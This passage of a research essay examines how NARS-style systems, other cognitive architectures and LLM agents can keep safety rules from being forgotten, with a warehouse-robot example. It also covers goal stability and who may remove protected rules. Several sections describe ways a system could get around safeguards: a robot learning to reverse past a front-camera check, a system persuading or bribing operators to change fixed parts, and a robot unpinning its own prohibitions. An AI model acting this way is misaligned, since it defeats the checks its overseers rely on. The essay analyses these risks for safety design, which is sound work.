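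If the reminders stop, for example because the program that sends them crashes, the rule fades at its usual pace, and the robot has no reason to notice. Wang and colleagues' list of mental operations includes "remind", which lets the system activate a concept itself. A robot could in principle use it to rehearse its own safety rules, but it would first have to derive the goal of doing so, and that goal can also fade.

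### A check inside the operation

The last design puts the check outside NARS memory, in the function that starts the motors. The function reads a sensor and does not start them if a person is in the aisle. This works with existing versions of NARS, since an engineer writes the function anyway, and it blocks the movement whichever of the four failures occurred. It is the only one of the seven designs that stops a robot whose delivery goal has outweighed the prohibition.

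It also covers a danger unrelated to forgetting. ONA learns what its operations do by trying some at random, which Hammer and Lofthouse call motor babbling. It stops trying an operation at random in a given situation once it has a sufficiently confident implication about that operation there. A person in the aisle is a rare situation, so the robot may still be experimenting when one appears. If this stopping condition is taken literally, even a confident belief about braking would only stop the robot from trying the brakes at random, not from trying other operations. Since a random operation doesn't come from a goal, no rule in memory is sure to prevent it. Wang and colleagues also mention that experimental operations "bring risks and dangers".

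A check fails if its sensor fails, and it covers only the functions that contain it. Version 0.9.1 of ONA can learn compound operations, in which one operation passes its result to another. The engineer should therefore put the check in the lowest-level function that moves the wheels, so every compound has to go through it. Wang and colleagues also plan to let a future OpenNARS register new operations while running, and each new one would need its own check.

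A check that only stops the robot from starting can't help once it is moving, so the engineer would also need a routine that monitors the sensor and applies the brakes without waiting for a decision from NARS. A check can only enforce rules that a programmer can state in terms of sensor readings, which includes "don't drive while a person is in the aisle" but not "don't frighten the visitors."

### OpenCog and Soar

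*Lifelong Forgetting* (Goertzel, 2012) describes how OpenCog, a separate project that aims at general intelligence, manages a network of items called atoms. Each atom has a short-term importance, which governs processor time, and a long-term importance, which governs memory. When main memory is full, OpenCog removes the atoms with the lowest long-term importance. It saves each one to disk or deletes it, depending on a single bit called VLTI.

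This bit is similar to a flag against deletion, but it doesn't keep the atom in main memory. Links to a saved atom can remain, but following them requires loading the atom from disk. Goertzel says this takes a lot of resources and reserves it for special circumstances. A robot with such a memory could recover its warehouse rule, but probably not within a second.

OpenCog's approach is more useful for protecting the supporting beliefs. Goertzel points out that a network of 1,000 concepts can be worth keeping even if none of them matters much alone, so a system has to consider whole networks when deciding what to forget. OpenCog raises the long-term importance of an atom in main memory if it is linked to relatively important atoms on disk that have few links to other atoms in main memory. This keeps a few members of the network in main memory, and the system can use them to retrieve the rest.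 An engineer could apply this to the 23 items of the warehouse rule by keeping *person* and *injury* in main memory and the others on disk, but the robot would have to load the missing beliefs before it could brake.

Soar, the architecture in Li and Laird's delivery experiments, can restrict forgetting to items that it can restore. A setting in its source file *wma.cpp* (2012) has two values. With "all", the program can remove any working-memory element that has its own decay record once its activation is too low. With "lti", it removes only elements attached to an item in long-term memory, and an all-or-nothing check prevents it from leaving half a description behind. The choice matters because elements can be forgotten quickly. At the default decay rate of 0.5 and threshold of −2, an element used only once is ready for removal after 55 decision cycles. Elements that the architecture itself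 creates have no decay record, so they are exempt under either setting.

A NARS could adopt the same principle and evict a belief only after saving a copy. That would prevent permanent loss, but it wouldn't have helped Li and Laird's robot, which had its goals in long-term memory and nothing to prompt it to retrieve them.

Soar also has a "fake forgetting" option, which identifies the elements it would remove but leaves them in place. OpenNARS and ONA would benefit from something similar, because an engineer could record, without putting anyone at risk, how often a safety rule would have been lost.

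### Agents built on language models

Agents built on language models have a similar problem. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at each step, so the agent has to shorten or discard its history during long tasks. Several papers from 2026 examine what gets lost.

Fofadiya and Tiwari (2026), in *Novel Memory Forgetting Techniques for Autonomous AI Agents*, score each memory by how recent it is, how often the agent has used it and how similar it is to the current query. The agent then keeps the set of memories with the highest total score that fits the budget. This score resembles usefulness in ONA, with relevance added, and it also has no term for the harm that a memory could prevent. For example, an allergy that the user mentioned once, months ago, would score low on all three measures until somebody asked about food.

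*Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (2026) measures this effect by testing methods that compress a model's cache, the stored results of its computations on earlier text. When the question was available before compression, the assistant recalled 83% to 87% of the safety-critical facts. When it wasn't, the assistant recalled at most 1%, compared with 97% when it kept everything. The warehouse robot faces the second case, because it has to choose what to forget before the person appears. The paper recommends keeping such facts in a separate memory that people can audit.

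Other designs protect certain content by type. In *Learning What Not to Forget* (2026), the agents always keep their system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the task and the most recent steps. Only older steps can be dropped, so a rule in the system prompt is safe, but a warning that arrives halfway through the task can be lost once it is no longer recent. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) allocates its budget first to protected blocks, such as the user's instructions. Selection by score alone left out about 37% of user messages at a budget setting of 0.1. The method also adds blocks that the chosen ones depend on, using up to 10% more space. A NARS could set a similar limit on how far flags spread to supporting beliefs, though this might leave a chain incomplete.

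*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) comes closest to a full design for pinning. Its method labels safety constraints when they enter memory, checks that they are still there after each round of compression, and reports the state as "Unsafe" if the pinned items don't fit. Such a report would be valuable in a NARS, because a full bag currently drops an item without any warning. The paper also tests a simpler repair, similar to entering a rule again, in which a later stage detects lost constraints and puts them back. This raised an existing compression tool's scores on three measurements from 0.55, 0.18 and 0.02 to 0.83, 0.65 and 0.60, a large improvement but still far from full recovery.

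*The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026), by contrast, proposes as future work that pins should weaken with time. It treats an agent's text like pages in a computer's memory. When memory is short, the system would release the pins on the least-used pages first. This suits a file that the agent no longer needs, but it would release the warehouse rule early, and at the busiest time.

These results are more informative about whether a rule is kept than about whether it is used. Whatever remains in a language model's context is part of the input for the next step, even if the model gives it little weight. A NARS works with only a few items per step, so a rule that survives in memory may still go unused.

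### Tests of pinning

Nobody seems to have published a test of a pinned item in a NARS. Xu's four case studies are the closest recent work, but they don't involve memory pressure or protected items. The effects described here for OpenNARS and ONA are therefore predictions from the published formulas.

Researchers could test these protections by adding conditions to the retention experiment outlined earlier. One group of runs would use an ordinary rule, a second a rule flagged against eviction, a third a flagged rule with flagged supporting beliefs, and a fourth a rule in a reserved store. If the analysis is right, the flagged rule will be in memory in every run, but the robot will take as long to use it as it would to use an ordinary rule that happened to survive. The third group should have fewer broken chains but the same delay, and only the fourth should have a shorter delay.

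The outcome of such a test is easiest to predict for deletion and hardest for outweighing, which also depends on the competing goals. On the published designs, the seven methods should compare as follows:

| Design | Deletion | Delay | Broken chain | Outweighing | Possible without new NARS code? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest budget at input | Helps for seconds | Helps for seconds | No | No | Yes in OpenNARS; no advantage in ONA |
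| Durability near 1 | Helps until the goal counts as achieved | Same | No | No | Yes in OpenNARS, below 1; only globally in ONA |
| High quality | Partly | Slightly | No | No | Only if the version accepts quality as input; not in ONA |
| Flag against eviction | Yes | No | If it covers the supporting beliefs | No | Not in OpenNARS; perhaps in ONA since 0.8.2 |
| Reserved store | Yes | Yes, for a few rules | If it holds the supporting beliefs | No | No |
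| Repeated entry | While reminders continue | Partly; best for goals in ONA | If it includes the supporting beliefs | Partly, by adding evidence | Yes |
| Check in the operation | Blocks the action anyway | Blocks the action anyway | Blocks the action anyway | Blocks the action | Yes, in the code around NARS |

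## Whether protection is compatible with insufficient knowledge and resources

Pinning a rule might make the warehouse robot safer and still be wrong for a NARS. The case against it goes like this:

- Under AIKR, a system needs a finite capacity, steps that take constant time, and openness to any task and any evidence.
- A pinned item keeps its resources whatever experience shows.
- Pinning therefore breaks the design.

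Nobody seems to have published this exact argument, but it has support in the literature. Xu writes that under AIKR a system can't treat its object-level knowledge (what it knows about the world, as opposed to the rules of its logic) as permanent axioms, because input keeps arriving and resources are limited. But the argument is too hasty, because it doesn't separate finite capacity, constant time and openness, which each limit pinning in a different way.

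### Finite capacity

A small fixed set of items takes up space but leaves the rest of memory working as before. The warehouse rule and its supporting beliefs needed 47 concepts. Twenty rules of that size that shared no concepts would need 940, or about 1.2% of the 80,000 places in the Prolog port.

The link bags are a tighter limit. The concept *person* has room for only 100 term-links, so 100 safety rules that each pinned one link there would fill the bag. The robot could then never add a term-link from *person* to anything new it learned about people. An engineer would need to limit pins in every bag as well as in memory as a whole.

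Pinned items also take processing time if the engineer fixes their priority. Suppose the ordinary concepts have priorities that add up to 4,000 (80,000 concepts with an average of 0.05), and the engineer adds n items held at 1.0. Together these take n/(4,000 + n) of the selections:

| Items held at 1.0 | Share of selections | Average wait for one of them | Extra waiting time for ordinary items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
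| 100 | 2.4% | 4,100 draws | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 5,000 draws | 25% |
| 4,000 | 50% | 8,000 draws | 100% |

(In a bag that takes one item per visit from each of 1,000 occupied levels, the top level gets only 0.2% of the visits, whether it holds 100 items or 1,000.)

Protecting 100 items takes few resources but does little good, because each item has a 2.4% chance of being drawn in the 100 cycles the robot has to start braking. Guaranteeing that the robot starts braking in time takes far more. If getting from the sighting to the brakes takes four steps, and the program must always complete them within 100 cycles, the engineer has to reserve 4% of all steps for that one rule. Twenty-five such rules would leave no time for parcels, unless the program could release the reserved steps while nobody was in sight.

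Finite capacity therefore limits how many rules operators can pin but doesn't rule out pinning. If the system is allowed to pin items itself, however, pinned items can eventually fill its memory. Suppose the robot pins one concept every 10,000 cycles and never releases any. At 10 milliseconds per cycle, it has 4,000 pinned concepts after about 4.6 days and 80,000 after about 93 days. From then on, it can't store new concepts and is no longer open to new tasks.

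Each of those pins could have been reasonable on the evidence at the time. For example, the robot might pin its derived goal of keeping the gate to aisle 4 shut, and the goal would still be pinned when a fire broke out. A quota of 100 pins would keep memory open. But once the quota was full, the robot would have to drop one pin to add another. If it dropped the least used one, the rule about people in the aisle could be among the first to go, so it's safer if only the operators can pin.

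### Constant time

Wang describes the working cycle in *A General Theory of Intelligence* as an algorithm that takes a small constant time. This excludes work that grows with the contents of memory, but it leaves room for a fixed amount of extra work. The protective designs differ in this respect:

| Design | Extra work | Growth with the number of rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed priority, durability or quality | Almost none | None |
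| Flag, with flagged items in the ordinary lists | Skipping flagged items when looking for one to evict | Up to one skip per flagged item |
| Flag, with flagged items in lists of their own | Almost none | None |
| Reserved store | A fixed number of steps per round | None, but each rule gets fewer turns |
| Repeated entry | One input per rule in each interval | Proportional |
| Check in the operation | One test per condition when the operation runs | Proportional |
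| Comparing every action with every stored rule | One comparison per rule | Proportional |

If one comparison takes 0.1 milliseconds, scanning ten rules takes 1 millisecond and scanning 1,000 takes 100 milliseconds, ten times the length of the robot's cycle. Capping the list at ten rules would keep even the scan within 1 millisecond. The scan becomes a problem when the list can grow, which is another reason not to let the system add rules.

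Capping the number of rules doesn't help if the program has to prove that an action is safe. To find out whether fetching a parcel could lead to an injury, it would have to follow the consequences through its beliefs. With ten relevant beliefs at each step, there are 10,000 chains of four steps and a million chains of six. A NARS has the resources to compare a proposed operation with a few fixed conditions, but not to search everything that might follow from it.

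### Openness, and what a pin holds fixed

Permanence alone can't rule out protecting a safety rule, because every NARS has permanent parts. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang writes that the core, which includes the inference rules and the control mechanism, never changes, and that the operations usually stay the same too, apart from tools that the system can use only for a time. Wang also thinks each system should keep its parameters fixed, such as the constant k in the confidence formula, although the values can differ between systems, as personalities differ between people.

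Engineers can load the initial memory with whatever they like, but later experience can revise it. Wang thus separates a fixed, general mechanism from revisable content. A belief about aisles and forklifts is content, so pinning it would violate this separation, but a check inside the drive operation would not, even if it enforced the same rule.

Whether crossing that line does harm depends on what the engineer holds fixed: the rule's place in storage, its share of attention, its truth-value or desire-value, or its meaning.

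Protecting a belief from deletion does the least harm, because the system can still revise it and so doesn't treat it as a permanent axiom. A non-axiomatic system can accept beliefs protected this way as long as their number is limited.

A fixed share of attention interferes more with the design, because NARS is supposed to distribute its processing time according to experience. If a rule never turns out to be useful, the time spent on it is wasted, though this is a small loss at 2.4% of selections. The system can still accept any input and revise any belief, including the pinned one.

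The objection to pinning is right about truth-values, because a fixed truth-value is an axiom. If the operators fix the frequency of the belief "driving towards a person leads to injury" at 1, the robot will predict an injury every time, and no number of uneventful drives can correct the belief. The error also spreads to whatever the robot derives from it.

Desire-values are a harder case. Formally they are also truth-values, but they refer to a desired state that only summarizes the system's current goals. When operators permanently give the robot the anti-goal "injury", they are partly deciding what the desired state is, and nothing that happens in the warehouse could prove them wrong about that. On this reading, a fixed value for an original goal is more like an instruction than a belief. It still departs from Wang's design, in which an event's desire-value reflects all the goals the system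 has considered. For example, the robot could no longer accept a scratched hand to prevent a broken leg unless the operators had fixed separate anti-goals of different strengths.

Fixing a rule's meaning is the form of protection least compatible with NARS. The meaning of *person* consists of its relations to other terms, so the operators would have to freeze those relations and stop the robot from adding new ones. The robot then couldn't learn that contractors are persons, so fixing the meaning would make the rule less safe.

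The argument from AIKR therefore rules out pinning truth-values and meanings, but not pinning a limited number of items in storage. Pinning attention or original goals is a trade-off that engineers can reasonably make.

### Wang's case for education

Wang would rely mainly on the system's experience to make it safe. He considers intelligence morally neutral because the same mechanism can work with any goals. A system's behavior depends on its goals, beliefs and actions, which come mostly from its experience. He concludes that people can't design an AI to be friendly to humans and have to teach it to be friendly instead.

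Teachers would choose the system's early experience and release the system into an open environment once it was mature enough. Engineers could copy the educated memory into other systems, which would not need to be taught the same way. Wang does allow the initial memory to contain safety rules, including goals in the spirit of Asimov's laws of robotics and "many more detailed requirements and regulations", but the system could revise them all later.

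After that, contact with others would largely shape the system's goals. The system receives rewards and punishments that depend on how well its goals fit with theirs, and *A General Theory of Intelligence* treats morality as something it acquires in this way. Wang thinks that over a long time the system may form a fairly stable set of long-term goals, comparable to a personality.

In his exchange of letters with Muehlhauser, Wang compares designers to parents, who cannot be required to have only "safe" babies. He thinks designers could guarantee safety only by fixing a system's goals, knowledge and resources together, and that the result would be an ordinary computer.

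Wang also rejects AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's assumption that an AI might remain "knowably stable in its goals" while it modifies itself. According to the extract from Wang's 2012 paper in the forum post *Pei Wang*, only an axiomatic system with unlimited resources could know the consequences of its actions accurately enough.

These are good arguments against a guarantee of safe behavior, but much weaker ones against a modest pin. Fixing everything would remove the system's ability to adapt, but it doesn't follow that fixing one anti-goal among tens of thousands of items would. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang calls a system "instinctive", as opposed to intelligent, when all its beliefs are innate. A robot with 22 permanent beliefs and a memory full of acquired ones doesn't fit that description.

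Commenters on the page that reproduces Muehlhauser and Wang's exchange disputed the comparison of AI with children. One wrote that people are terrible at educating children, and that an AI would lack the familiar drives and physical limits that make most humans predictable. Another replied that children on average grow up to be average people, which is good enough. A third asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. A more hopeful objection was that teachers could control an AI's education far more closely than any child's. Wang thinks nobody can fully control the experience of a complicated system.

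The comparison has another weakness for NARS, because lessons go into the same memory as everything else. In the earlier ONA example, if a teacher had made the robot use a hazard concept 50 times, the concept would last only about 83 minutes without further use. It would last no longer in a second robot that received a copy of the memory. Wang writes that education isn't a one-time event, but for a rare hazard this means somebody has to keep repeating the lesson, which is the same as re-entering the rule at intervals.

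### Commitments that shouldn't depend on recent use

Wang accepts the loss of low-priority goals partly because some of them may appear again. This is reasonable for a derived goal. If the robot forgets that it wanted the gate shut, it can derive that goal again from its concern for people. But an original goal isn't derived from any other goal in the system. If the robot loses the goal of not hurting anyone, it probably won't regain it unless somebody enters it again, and by then the robot may already have hurt someone.

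Recent use is also poor evidence of what a safety rule is worth. If a rule about shelves goes unused for a month, the robot probably doesn't need it. But a rule about people in the aisle goes unused whenever the aisle is empty, no matter how bad an accident would be. In principle, the robot could learn from experience how bad an accident would be, but someone would have to be injured first.

Other designers who accept AIKR keep part of the system fixed. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, adopt Wang's assumption as a basis for AERA, a control architecture that models its environment and rewrites much of its own program. They exclude the management of motivations from this rewriting because the system might otherwise get around its designers' constraints. They call the result "bounded autonomy".

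Nivel and colleagues show that designers can combine AIKR with a protected motivational part, at least on paper. Their prototype learned to hold a spoken and visual conversation with people by watching others do it, so the fixed part didn't prevent it from learning a complex task. This didn't test whether it would keep a rarely used constraint. Their design also protects less than a pin would, because it fixes the procedure that manages goals but doesn't guarantee that any individual goal will be pursued. When resources run short, they want the system to concentrate on its most important tasks and postpone or discard other primary objectives. A designer who followed this approach would have to make sure that the fixed procedure ranked the warehouse rule above the parcels.

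### Goertzel's metagoals

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, also wants some stability, but he doubts that immutable parts can provide it in systems at or above the human level. He expects the adaptable parts of such a system to find ways around the fixed ones. The system might also persuade or bribe people to change the fixed parts. He thinks an exact copy of somebody's goals probably wouldn't be coherent, because human values are ambiguous and keep developing.

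Even a simple learner could work around a fixed part. Suppose the check in the drive function uses only the front camera, and the robot happens to turn around, reverse down an occupied aisle and deliver the parcel on time. ONA would count this as evidence for turning around first. Successful deliveries would be enough to reinforce the habit, even if the robot had no plan to evade the check.

In place of fixed parts, Goertzel proposes metagoals, which are goals about how the system's other goals may change. In the simplest version, the system tries to make each change in its goals smaller than the one before:

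d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t − N)), with c < 1

G(t) stands for the goals at time t, N is an interval, and d measures how different two sets of goals are. If the first change has size 0.1 and c is 0.8, later changes must stay below 0.08, 0.064 and so on. All the changes then add up to less than 0.1/(1 − 0.8), or 0.5.

The condition makes goals settle, but not necessarily near where they started. A robot that dropped its safety goal in the first interval and changed less and less afterwards would satisfy it. If random disturbances add 0.01 to every change, the changes level off at about 0.05 and never shrink to 0. Goertzel expects the metagoal to prevent unbounded drift even then, but it limits only the size of each step. A hundred steps of 0.05 in the same direction would add up to 5, ten times the earlier maximum.

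Goertzel bases the proposal on the Contraction Mapping Theorem. Under this theorem, if a process always brings any two starting points closer together by a factor below 1, repeating it leads to the same end point from everywhere. He argues that the metagoal makes the whole system develop this way on average. If it did, a robot that starts with the goal of protecting people and one that starts without it would end up with the same distribution of goals, so the operators' initial choice would make no difference in the long run. A robot that kept its goals perfectly wouldn't meet the theorem's condition, because two such robots would stay as far apart as they began.

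The paper sketches proofs, and Goertzel lists seven ways the reasoning could fail. Several would matter in a warehouse. The system may devote too little effort to the metagoal, or gradually erode it through self-modification. The measure d may also fail to detect an important change. If a robot has 1,000 goals and d weighs them equally, losing the safety goal changes only 0.1% of the total.

His simplest version keeps the metagoal and d fixed, so it still relies on immutable parts. In later versions both may change, but slowly. He also suggests a hybrid that switches between strategies, allowing faster change when the system's ordinary goals have gone badly unfulfilled for a long time. For the warehouse robot, this faster change would come at the wrong time, because a safety rule that often stops deliveries leaves the delivery goals unfulfilled. The hybrid would therefore let goals change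 faster when the pressure against the safety rule was greatest.

Nobody seems to have published a reply to the proposal, but Goertzel has continued to use the idea. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, describe a framework called MetaMo, whose condition is

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y) + ε, with c < 1

Here x and y are two motivational states and F is one update. The extra term ε allows two systems to remain up to ε/(1 − c) apart, so some effect of the starting goals can survive. MetaMo also restricts updates more tightly near safety boundaries than elsewhere. This is closer to what the warehouse needs, because it treats a change to a safety goal differently from a change to a parcel goal. Somebody still has to define the boundaries, and in a NARS the definition would have to be stored where decay and eviction can't reach it.

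### When a pinned rule is wrong

Suppose the robot is standing in front of a fire exit when the alarm goes off. People run into the aisle, and the pinned rule forbids driving while anyone is there, so the robot keeps blocking the exit. A check in the drive function would have the same effect. The operators wrote a sensible rule but didn't think of this case, which is the kind of ignorance that AIKR assumes.

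Rules can also become outdated. The warehouse might put up a fence between the robots' lane and a footpath in the same aisle. The camera would still detect people in the aisle all day, so the robot would hardly move. If the operators had protected the belief that driving near people leads to injury only from deletion, uneventful drives could still correct it. But a working prohibition stops the robot from driving while people are present, so it can't learn that the fence protects them, and the operators have to make the correction.

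Operators shouldn't try to correct a pinned rule by entering its opposite, which would make later revisions harder and would have no effect on a fixed desire-value. They need a separate command to remove the pin. Once it is removed, they can delete the rule or leave it to ordinary revision. They would also have to look for goals and habits that the robot derived from the rule, since these don't disappear with it.

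Who may give the command to unpin a rule matters as much as having the command. If the robot can remove its own pins, three delivery orders that outweigh a prohibition might also be enough to unpin it. If anyone who can type Narsese can remove pins, a colleague in a hurry will do so. If nobody can, the robot will keep blocking the fire exit. The remaining option is to let a few named operators remove pins through a channel that the robot has no operation to use. Goertzel's worry about persuasion still applies to these operators, but barely for a robot that fetches parcels.

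*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) sets out one such division of authority for AI agents. It arranges goals in five layers, with an immutable "safety constitution" at the top, followed by the founding mission, the owner's goal, an objective for self-improvement and the current task. Lower layers may narrow higher ones but not override them. The agent may adopt a new subgoal on its own only if the change is reversible, adds no permissions, and has a measurable result and a limit on time or budget. The owner must approve changes to the founding mission, the privacy policy or the limit on the agent's autonomy.

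In the warehouse, the rule about driving in aisles would belong in a layer that the owner can change, because fences and exits change. Only a rule as general as avoiding injury would go in the top layer. Even a general rule can be badly worded, as Xu's paradox shows for goals like "no injury", so the operators also need a way to change the top layer, perhaps one that requires two people and a restart.

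Each pin could also have a review date. If a pin expired on that date because nobody had renewed it, the rule would lose its protection without anyone noticing. It would be safer for the robot to keep the rule, stop accepting deliveries and ask for a decision.
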